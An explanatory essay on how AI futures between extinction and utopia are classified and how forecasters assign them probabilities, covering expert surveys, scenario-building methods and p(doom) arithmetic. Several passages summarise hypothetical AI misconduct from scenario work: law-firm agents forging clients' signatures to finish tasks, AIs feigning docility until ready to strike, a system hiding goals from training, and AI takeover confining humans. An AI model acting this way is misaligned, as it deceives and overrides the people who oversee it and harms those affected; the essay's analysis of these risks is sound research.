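# AI futures between utopia and catastrophe: how they are classified and how probable forecasters think they are

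## What lies between utopia and catastrophe

Many possible futures with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) lie between the two that dominate public argument, in which AI either kills everyone or brings a utopia of abundance. An intermediate world is an AI future that is neither a catastrophe nor a near-ideal outcome. One way to end up in such a world is "muddling through", in which societies handle AI with partial, reactive fixes and never decisively succeed or fail.

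The probability a forecaster assigns to futures between extinction and utopia depends on what they count as a catastrophe, how good a future must be to count as near-ideal, and the date by which the outcome must have arrived. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same events and still report very different probabilities for these intermediate futures.

### How much changes, and how good the result is

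A forecast about AI can concern the size of the change or the value of the result, and people often run the two together.

The statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed a "Technological Richter Scale" in his book *On the Edge* to rate the size of a technology's impact. The blogger Zvi quotes it at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The scale is logarithmic, so each whole step stands for ten times the impact, and inventions become rarer as the numbers rise. Credit cards are a low 7. Electricity, cars and the internet are 8s, and agriculture and the printing press are 9s. A 10 opens a new epoch for the whole planet, and AI taking over humanity's dominant position would qualify. A high score doesn't mean that a technology is beneficial, since Silver also rates nuclear weapons a 9.

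Some scenario writers classify futures only by how much AI changes the world. In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) call a future "low" if new AI has little effect, "medium" if it has large effects without reaching superintelligence, and "high" if superintelligence arrives, whether it brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. A "medium" future can therefore be miserable, and the one they describe mostly is. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak treat whether a future is good as a separate question from how much AI changes. They describe a good world and a bad one that rest on similar technical assumptions, and concede that different people could call the same future good or bad.

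The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks about both scales. It regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being a level 8 technology by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, which leaves about 30% for level 7 and below. On the question about value, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42.0% of the public.

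Multiplying these results together would be a mistake, because the first is an average of respondents' probabilities about human society in 2040, while the second is a count of respondents' answers about one country over a longer period. The published figures therefore don't show how good these experts expect a level 9 world to be.

Zvi agrees with Silver that a level 10 outcome is either very good or very bad. He thinks bad is more likely, because he expects machines smarter than people to take control of the future fairly quickly. If he is right, a middling outcome mostly depends on AI stopping at level 8 or 9, and he finds it hard to picture a 9 that does not become a 10 soon afterwards. The weak point in this argument is the premise that enormous change cannot have a mediocre result, which depends a lot on how good an outcome must be to count as "very good".

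### What the middle contains

The futures in the middle have very little in common apart from being there.

AI might fall short of expectations. Aaronson and Barak compare this case to nuclear power, whose seemingly limitless promise remains mostly unrealised decades later. Even in this scenario, they assume that AI has a significant impact.

AI might instead bring large benefits while civilisation stays recognisable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes gains that LEAP's forecasters associate with rapid progress, among them a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate. But as the title indicates, people may be no happier. They would still have gained a lot by becoming richer and living ten years longer, though not many of them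 would call it utopia.

A third possibility is lasting harm that stops short of collapse. In a scenario by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, social media filled with AI-generated content becomes increasingly addictive while firms stop hiring for office work. By the summer of 2027, 46% of people aged 25 to 30 report having no close human friends. They offer this as a concrete illustration and expect to be wrong about details. Political harm can last too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

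Another possibility is a multipolar world, in which several states, firms or AI systems hold power and none dominates. For example, three countries might have AI systems of similar strength, so that each can deter the others but none can dictate terms. Zvi doubts one of the arguments he lists for things turning out fine, that the AIs in such a world will fail to coordinate with one another and people will be safe as a result. He thinks competition pushes everyone to hand more and more decisions to AI, because anyone who refuses loses ground to those who don't.

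Finally, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might succeed only in part. Partially aligned systems mostly do what some people intend but fail others, or fail in some conditions. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues imagine AI agents at a law firm that cannot reach clients for authorisation, so they forge the clients' electronic signatures and get the firm's work done. In their written reasoning, the agents note that the forgery is illegal and conclude that nobody will care.

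Someone who gives 70% to "the middle" has therefore not said much until they add which of these they have in mind.

### Where catastrophe begins

Extinction means the death of all humans or, in some surveys, nearly all humans. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the thing to fear is *premature* extinction. She adds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by other intelligent, sentient beings, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A forecaster who agrees could expect humans to disappear and still not report a catastrophe. Most surveys define the outcome only by how many humans survive,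 which at least makes the question clear.

The tournament defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and LEAP uses the same threshold. With about eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. An event that kills more than 50 people but fewer than 800 million falls outside the formal definition of catastrophe, so a world can suffer several such disasters and still lie between utopia and catastrophe.

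"Existential catastrophe" causes the most trouble, because it takes in futures in which nobody dies. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts such risks into four classes:

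- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most productive economy and the greatest control over nature that are feasible);
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets that far;
- flawed realisation, where it reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed;
- subsequent ruination, where it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

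Permanent stagnation includes what Bostrom calls plateauing, in which progress flattens out for good, perhaps somewhat above today's level. For example, a stable global regime could block further technological change. Life under such a regime might be quite comfortable, and most people would call it a middling future, but by Bostrom's definition it is an existential catastrophe.

Conversely, an event can meet the death-count definition of catastrophe without meeting Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and the rest of human history would still lie ahead.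 Such a war would be a catastrophe by the tournament's count, but it would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition only if the survivors never recovered.

The word "permanent" also makes forecasts hard to check. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world. Shortly afterwards, observers might reasonably call this an existential catastrophe, but they could not know that the regime would last. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, they would have to wait for the rest of history. Greaves therefore leans towards definitions based on expected loss, the loss one should anticipate given the evidence at the time. People can use such definitions to make decisions, but two panels could still disagree about whether the same regime was a catastrophe.

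This ambiguity also affects p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, because it is unclear which disasters count as comparable. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI ends in something "as bad as human extinction". Those percentages are shares of respondents, though people sometimes quote such figures as the probability of doom. The phrase "as bad as" also includes futures in which humans survive.

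### Where utopia begins

The upper boundary gets less attention, but moving it can change the size of the middle even more. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets it very high. It defines the "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a "eutopia" as a future with at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%.

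They define the percentages using gambles. Suppose you could either have some good future for certain or toss a fair coin between eutopia and near-term extinction. If the coin toss is the better option, then eutopia is more than twice as good as that future. This is a demanding standard, because many people would refuse the toss for any future that was merely very pleasant, and so would rate that future at half of eutopia or more.

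Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a "common-sense utopia" could miss most of the value within reach. In this world, a hundred billion people live at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. War is gone and nature has been restored. Yet this civilisation might be tiny compared with one spread across the galaxy. It might also treat digital minds as property, which would count against it if such minds matter morally. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future behaves like a product of many factors rather than a sum, so one bad factor greatly reduces the total. For example, ten factors that each reach 90% of their best multiply to about 35%, well under the threshold for a mostly-great future.

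The argument depends on contestable ethics, above all the idea that a much bigger population of happy beings is much better, and the authors say that their conclusion does not seem intuitively obvious. But it shows how far the boundary between utopia and the middle can move with the standard used. Under their standard, nearly every future in which humanity survives could count as intermediate, including some that most people would call paradise. Under an everyday standard, a common-sense utopia counts as utopia, which lowers the probability of an intermediate future. The argument also undercuts the idea that the biggest changes must end very well or very badly, since a galaxy-wide civilisation could get something important wrong and finish far from both extremes.

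### What kind of probability

Probability in this field means something like what Bostrom describes, the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available, because the future can't be repeated to count how often each outcome occurs. Surveys collect people's estimates of that confidence. Superforecasters have a proven record of making such estimates, but *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents the tournament's results, describes them as accurate "over short time horizons". No one yet knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

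Many of the forecasts are conditional: they give the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 10% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving. The unconditional risk through that route is 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%. For the total risk from AI, the forecaster must add the other route:

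P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(catastrophe | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

The vertical bar means "given". If weaker AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 1%, the second route adds 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.4%, and the total is 6.4%. Quoting the 10% without its condition overstates this person's estimate of the risk by more than half.

The condition, AGI, loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the exact test varies between forecasts. LEAP requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers, which include Grace and her colleagues' survey, instead use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do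 every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because HLMI covers physical work and LEAP's AGI does not, forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, conditional on that, a median year of 2050. Someone who held both views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and so would not expect it by then. This figure is only a rough guide to the group, because medians taken across a panel need not multiply this way. The forecast was also a metaprediction, meaning that the experts predicted what a panel would later judge to have happened, in this case whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists.

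LEAP's risk forecasts are also conditional. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The overall risk also depends on how likely each pace is. For example, a forecaster who accepted both figures, gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, and ignored any pace in between would arrive at an overall risk of 4.4%. For a catastrophe by 2030, the panel's figures are 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, so the same weights give an overall risk of less than 0.4%.

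## How scenario exercises divide up AI futures

To estimate the probability of a future between utopia and catastrophe, a forecaster needs a list of futures to divide the 100% among. Many people have written such lists, usually for other purposes, in three main ways. Some draw a decision tree, where each answer to a question rules out some futures. Some cross two axes, such as fast or slow progress and concentrated or dispersed power, and describe the future in each corner. Others use morphological analysis, listing the uncertain factors and the values each could take, then discarding the inconsistent combinations.

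The classes in a list should be exclusive and exhaustive if people are going to assign probabilities to them, so that every future belongs to exactly one class. Overlapping classes let the same future count twice, and gaps leave some of the probability unassigned. Classes that combine the speed of AI progress with the value of the result can also leave out what some people expect. If the only fast future on a list is terrible, people who expect fast progress and a tolerable result have no class to choose.

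### A tree with five leaves

In 2023 Aaronson and Barak, both theoretical computer scientists, sorted AI futures into five worlds. They took the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds corresponding to possible answers to the central open problems of complexity theory and cryptography. Three questions lead to the leaves of their tree:

1. Does AI run out of steam fairly soon? If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle. The cost of data and computing power might climb so steeply with reliability that people remain the better choice for most jobs. AI still takes over some work and raises productivity, but the 21st century is not the century of AI.
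2. If AI doesn't fizzle, will civilisation recognisably continue? If so, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, and people go on using it as a tool. If not, AIs improve themselves without human data or human-provided hardware, and come to resemble a new species.
3. Is the outcome good? Where civilisation continues, the good outcome is Futurama, in which AI reduces poverty and widens access to healthcare and education. The bad one is AI-Dystopia, in which AI increases surveillance, enriches a tiny elite and removes an old check on oppression, namely that human subordinates can refuse an order. Where civilisation does not recognisably continue, the AIs either look after humanity like benevolent gods (Singularia) or cause its extinction, perhaps out of mere indifference (Paperclipalypse).

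Three of the tree's five leaves, AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, are intermediate worlds on most definitions. The tree also helps explain some policy disagreements. Aaronson and Barak think regulation matters little if AI fizzles, should mainly stop power from concentrating if the choice is between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and could do almost nothing about Paperclipalypse unless it were draconian. One reader commented that people who worry about AI disagree because some are trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, while others are trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse.

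The tree has problems as a set of classes to bet on, and Aaronson and Barak acknowledge most of them. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we already live in exactly one of them, even if no one knows which. Aaronson and Barak's worlds, by contrast, can mix, and humanity could move from one to another. In their account of Paperclipalypse, AIs that aren't yet ready to strike pretend to be the docile tools of Futurama, so people living through that period would reasonably report that they were in Futurama. A forecast over the five worlds therefore needs a date, and even then the judges could get the answer wrong.

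The five worlds don't cover everything either. John Preskill asked in the comments where the world in which we all become cyborgs fits. Aaronson replied that it would probably be Singularia for people who would love being a cyborg, AI-Dystopia for people who would hate it, and Futurama for everyone else. So people who agree on the facts of a future can still classify it differently, depending on how much they would like living in it.

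The tree has a more serious gap on the branch where civilisation does not recognisably continue, because the only leaves there are paradise and extinction. Another commenter pointed out that it has no leaf for a world that changes quickly and dramatically, with such a mixture of good and bad that people can't agree on whether it got better. Zvi believes that the very largest changes end either very well or very badly. That belief is disputable, but anyone who answers questions using this tree has to accept it first.

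### Crossed axes

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) defines four scenarios by how far AI advances by 2030 and how well workers' skills keep up. In "Supercharged Progress", for example, AI advances exponentially, the workforce is ready, and productivity soars. If both measures have clear cut-offs, every future falls into exactly one scenario, which is not true of the five worlds. But the two measures don't cover anything else, including whether the AI is safe and who controls it.

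Some official scenario sets classify futures only by the speed of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI safety report 2026*, as summarised by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, plateau or continue. These categories, like the slow and rapid scenarios that the Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel, don't specify whether people are better off. The probability that progress continues therefore doesn't help much in estimating how likely a world between utopia and catastrophe is.

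Scenarios can overlap when a list sorts them by more than one criterion. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, written for policymakers in the G7 countries, has four scenarios, called flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first and last describe how capable AI becomes, while the other two describe who leads. If several countries built AGI, the result would fit both the multipolar and AGI scenarios, and a forecaster would have to count it twice or pick one arbitrarily.

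The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also uses two axes in *The future of AI*. The first is whether progress is fast, driven by AI that automates AI research, or gradual. The second is whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. The centre then tells five stories, each with two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
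| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow but useful applications | A bright winter: cheap, modest AI spreads widely and people have time to adapt | Decentralised mayhem: researchers break the safeguards on a freely available model, hackers use the uncensored versions and cybercrime surges |
| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable AI agents and consolidate their power | The agent economy: growth rises modestly and European models compete | Silicon blackmail: American firms suspend services in Europe in a fight over regulation |
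| Diplomacy | Alarming incidents push governments to cooperate | Licensed utopia: AI is safe and widely beneficial, but a few licensed firms corner the market | Unstable pause: trust erodes and cooperation stalls |
| Arms race | The United States and China race with state backing | Hot war: each country strikes the other's data centres | Multipolar world: an uneasy truce leaves three blocs in balance |
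| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | The cognitive revolution: there is abundance, and humanity pauses to decide what it wants | Loss of control: AIs with goals of their own take over |

Two axes with two settings each give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. Knowing only that progress is fast and power is dispersed is not always enough to identify the scenario.

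Most of the ten endings are intermediate worlds. Even "Loss of control" doesn't end in extinction. The AIs set aside safe zones about the size of North America, where people live in comfort and perfect health as long as they don't try to leave. By 2196 birth rates have collapsed and 220 million people remain. On Bostrom's definition this is surely an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost control of its future. A survey that asks only about extinction would count it as survival. Aaronson and Barak's classification has no category for it, since it is neither Singularia nor Paperclipalypse.

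### Listing the factors and discarding combinations

The axes are only a guide for readers. The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios using morphological analysis and published enough detail for outsiders to follow the steps.

The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They cut these to nine, aiming for factors that were as causally independent as possible. For example, they dropped a public backlash because it matters mainly through its effect on other factors, such as whether countries sign a treaty. They dropped job losses because these largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes. The remaining nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others, and whether a binding agreement restricts advanced AI in at least 20 countries or regions, including the United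 States, the European Union and China.

Each of the nine factors gets a yes or a no, which gives 512 combinations. The team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, starting with pairs and triplets of factors because these are easier to judge than all nine at once. One pair they rejected was a state-backed race between the United States and China without automated AI research. They reasoned that governments would not make AI a high national security priority without the runaway gains that automated research would bring. Rejecting this pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical stories, a number they thought readers could manage, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

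The main advantage of this method is that critics can see which combinations were excluded and why. For example, someone who thinks governments would race on the mere hope of automated research can identify the 128 combinations to restore.

But the team also discarded futures that they considered plausible. They left out a fairly pleasant intermediate world with powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. They also nearly left out the balance of power in "Multipolar world". They at first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added the long standoff only after reviewers suggested that states might act with more restraint. If scenario writers tend to look for drama and policymakers tend to want warnings, sets like this one will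 under-represent the less dramatic intermediate futures.

The British government has used the same technique twice. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) started from five uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how people adopt it, and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other to reach a shortlist of 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely. These include "AI Disappoints", "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge".

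The update, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six uncertainties, because the team separated the loss of jobs from the adoption of AI. A society might use AI everywhere and still keep people in work. Each uncertainty now gets a score from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, different profiles. The team wrote up five:

- Slow Burn: AI progress slows after 2028, firms give AI little autonomy and the economy gains little.
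- Open Frontier: progress slows, but open-weight models almost catch up with the best closed ones. Many countries compete at the frontier, and attackers generally outpace defenders.
- Augmented Growth: AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, people remain involved in most work, and unemployment is stable.
- Transformation Economy: AI is just as capable, but two American companies dominate, British unemployment reaches recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad.
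- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economy grows as it did in the post-war boom while millions lose their jobs, and the leading system has concealed goals that it acquired in training.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but AI leads to a boom with plenty of jobs in one and to mass protests in the other. These two scenarios clearly separate how fast AI advances from how good the outcome is. The set doesn't make this separation at the top of the scale, because Take-Off, the only scenario with a capability score of 5, also has the lowest possible score for security. The set therefore has no scenario in which AI surpasses human experts by 2030 and stays under control.

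All five scenarios describe worlds between extinction and utopia in 2030, probably more because the date is early than because the team thinks AI is bound to have middling results. The team's key findings warn that AI could do existential harm if governments don't intervene, but in the scenarios, such a threat appears only as the most extreme possibility in Take-Off's outlook to 2040.

Morphological analysis also can't recover a factor that nobody listed. Chatham House's *putting the fizz into transformative futures* criticises mainstream futures work for relying on large, external, easily spotted drivers of change, which tend to reinforce mainstream views when used uncritically. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that none of its uncertainties focuses explicitly on social effects such as loneliness. It discusses these effects under other headings but doesn't score them separately.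 The friendlessness among young people in the scenario by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues could therefore occur in almost any of the five worlds.

### Long lists and chosen directions

*60+ Possible Futures*, a post on an internet forum, filters less strictly and lists 73 entries in eight groups. It first divides them by whether anyone builds AGI. In the futures without AGI, the reason could be a treaty, an unrelated extinction, a different path for civilisation or something stranger. The futures with AGI are grouped into those where we die, life stays "somewhat normal", we survive as very different humans, or AI optimises the universe.

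The author invites readers to assign a probability to each future, and promises to add any distinct suggestion with at least a 0.01% chance. A list this long comes closer to covering every possibility, but its entries overlap. "Lawful AI", which respects human rights, and "Democratic AI", which carries out only the policies people vote for, could easily be the same system. One commenter expects a hybrid of several entries and doubts that any single one will come true. The groups also mix good and bad futures. For example, the group for "very different humans" contains both "Simulated paradise AI" and "Torturing AI".

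The number of entries in each group is not a measure of how likely that group is. The list has 23 "somewhat normal" futures (32%) and 11 in which humanity dies out (15%), but splitting "Zoo-keeper AI" into a kind zoo-keeper and a strict one would add another entry to the normal group without making a normal future any more likely. Giving equal weight to each of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds would put extinction at 20%.

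Foresight Institute described just two futures. In its "Tool AI" pathway, powerful systems with limited agency assist people instead of acting autonomously, and might provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Its "d/acc" pathway, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, relies on dispersed development and on technologies that protect people. Foresight chose these futures because people often mention them but rarely work out the details. They aren't meant to cover every possibility, and they can overlap, since a decentralised society could also choose to build only tool AI.

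### One future in eight classifications

In a hypothetical 2030, the United States, China and a third bloc each have advanced AI, and none can dictate to the others. The world economy grows at an ordinary 3% a year. AI systems mostly do what their operators intend but sometimes cheat or fail, and governments use them to watch their citizens more closely every year.

| Classification | Where this future goes | What decides it |
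|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | AI-Fizzle, Futurama or AI-Dystopia | How much weight the judge gives to ordinary growth or to surveillance |
| Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | Medium | Large effects without superintelligence |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Unclear, perhaps "slows" or "continues" | AI's capability, which growth doesn't reveal |
| *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* | Multipolar AI | Who leads |
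| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau, or the "Multipolar world" ending of Arms race | Why growth is ordinary |
| Government Office for Science | Open Frontier | Many competitors, weak security and poor cooperation |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | Up to three groups | "Slow take-off AI", "Multipolar Cohabition" and "Partly aligned AI" all fit in part |
| Foresight Institute | Neither pathway | Tool AI needs reliable control, and d/acc is at odds with growing surveillance |

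The five worlds give the least stable answer, because different people could put the same future in different worlds. An economist who saw 3% growth might conclude that AI had fizzled. Someone who had just got access to a good AI doctor would call the same future Futurama, and a dissident would call it AI-Dystopia. A survey on the five worlds would therefore partly measure how respondents feel about surveillance.

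The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios show another difficulty, which is that two futures can look alike for a while but have very different prospects. In "Plateau", growth is ordinary because AI has reached its technical limits. In "Multipolar world", AI is extremely capable, but growth is held down. The great powers agree to pause some military AI, and because nobody can reliably tell ordinary commercial use from secret training, governments restrict commercial AI too, and markets crash. For a while, both worlds could have the same growth rate and the same three blocs. But the first might go on like that for decades, while the second could change completely in the week the truce breaks.

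The main objection to sorting futures by their outcomes is that it groups together worlds that have different causes and so will respond differently to the same policy. AI-Fizzle has this problem too. Aaronson and Barak note that many people blame politics more than technology for the disappointment of nuclear power, and they wonder whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat". An election could end a political fizzle but not a technical one. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, also use the history of atomic technology to argue that the effects of a new technology depend heavily on when and where it emerges. They recommend pairing each scenario for AI with a scenario for the society that receives it.

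Sorting by causes has the opposite drawback. Each of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios starts from one set of assumptions and then splits into two endings. In Take-off, people end up either with abundance or in an enclosure, and even an accurate probability for the scenario would leave open which. A forecaster can estimate the share of intermediate worlds only by sorting scenarios by outcome, but still has to ask what caused such a world to judge whether it would last.

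### Why many planners decline to give probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not assess how likely its scenarios are. It regards the future of AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that even the range of possibilities is unknown, and argues that neither more data nor more calculation can resolve this. The office's *futures toolkit edition 2* argues that ordinary forecasting models become less reliable as the world changes. Analysts can vary the inputs to get high, medium and low results, but the models still assume a fixed view of how the whole system works. Shahar Avin, an existential risk researcher who has compared methods for exploring AI futures, also concludes that no tool can reliably predict them, though such tools can make surprises less likely.

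The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions leading there, instead of concentrating on which was more probable. That is sensible for planning, because a government may need to prepare for a 5% chance of disaster, but a minister who sees that figure first may dismiss the scenario.

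Deep uncertainty is a less convincing reason for not giving probabilities, because the planners still make vague probability judgments. The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030, and the Centre for Future Generations calls scenarios without disruption "unlikely".

There are better reasons for not assigning probabilities to these particular scenarios. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five, so no single one can be said to come true. They also leave out any intervention by the British government, because officials are supposed to use them to test interventions. A probability for Take-Off would therefore assume that the British government does nothing. A scenario detailed enough to be useful in a workshop will almost certainly be wrong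 in some of its details, so the probability of it happening exactly as written is close to zero.

Foresight Institute worked around the overlap by teaming up with the forecasting platform Metaculus to turn milestones from its two pathways into separate questions, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. A milestone either happens by its date or doesn't, so forecasters can give it a probability without deciding which pathway the world is on. Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities for their five worlds, but forecasters on prediction platforms have since supplied some.

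## What a stated probability of doom leaves unsaid

People who worry about AI often sum up their view in a single number, p(doom). Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) collects several, from 2% for Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. A p(doom) of 10% implies a 90% chance that something else happens. That 90% might consist almost entirely of utopias or almost entirely of mediocre futures, and a reader can't tell which from the p(doom) alone.

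### The arithmetic of the remainder

Two forecasters with the same p(doom) can expect very different futures. Suppose both put it at 10%. One thinks that if AI doesn't kill us, it will probably cure most diseases and end poverty, so she gives utopia 80% and intermediate worlds 10%. The other expects AI to enrich a few firms and make most people's jobs a bit worse, so he gives utopia 2% and intermediate worlds 88%.

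If D is the probability of doom, U the probability of utopia and M the probability of an intermediate world, then:

M = 1 − D − U

U can be anything from 0 to 1 − D, so without a stated chance of utopia, all we know about the middle is:

0 ≤ M ≤ 1 − D

A p(doom) tightly limits the probability of futures between utopia and catastrophe only when it is high. Yudkowsky's figure leaves less than 10% for utopia and these middle futures combined, while Aaronson's leaves anywhere from 0% to 98% for the middle futures alone.

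The missing number can also matter more than the stated one. If doom is worth 0, utopia 100 and an intermediate world 30, the first forecaster's future is worth 83 on average and the second's about 28. If the first forecaster doubled their p(doom) to 20% and took the extra 10 points from utopia, their average would only fall to 73. The 30 is arbitrary, though, and for someone who rates an intermediate world at 90, the averages are 89 and about 81, so most of the gap disappears.

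### Takeovers that leave people alive

A narrow definition of doom makes the complement bigger, and the futures it adds are mostly not ones that anybody would call utopia.

A Forecasting Research Institute study compared people concerned about AI with people sceptical of the risk. The institute defined the main outcome, "existential catastrophe", as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse beginning before 2100. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million.

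One commenter said this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover, since the AIs would be running it and it would probably grow very fast. He also expected whoever was in power to keep some humans around. For example, AIs might kill billions of people and seize almost everything, but leave the survivors a trillionth of the resources in reach, which could still support an enormous population. Or they might obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. He granted that people could disagree about how bad the peaceful version is.

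If this commenter's total probability of such a catastrophe were 40%, he would answer the institute's question with 10%. The other 30 points would be included in the remaining 90%, so anyone who read that 90% as the chance that things turn out fine would be far too optimistic.

The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find a satisfactory test for an "unrecoverable dystopia". That is a fair defence, because someone has to be able to judge a forecasting question. As a check, the institute also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put this at 1%, about eight times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant put it at 32%.

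When someone states both a narrow and a broad probability of doom, the difference between them gives a minimum for the middle. If none of the extra cases is a utopia, then under the narrow definition:

D(broad) − D(narrow) ≤ M ≤ 1 − D(narrow)

### Paul Christiano's three numbers

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, is one of the few people to have published both kinds of number. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces his estimates with diagrams. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

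| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

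A reader could take any of the three totals as his p(doom). Astral Codex Ten's list, published shortly before his breakdown, puts it at 10–20%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, reporting on a podcast interview, puts it at about 50%.

The table also shows how much probability Christiano gives to ruined futures that still have many people in them. He puts takeover at 22% and takeover with mass death at 11%, which leaves 11% for takeovers that most people survive for at least the first decade. (The ten-year limit applies explicitly only to the deaths, but Christiano said that almost all of his takeover risk falls within those ten years.) Adding the 15% for other failures gives 26%. So if doom means that most humans die, his probability for the middle is between 26% and 80%. If doom means an irreversibly damaged future, it is between 0% and 54%.

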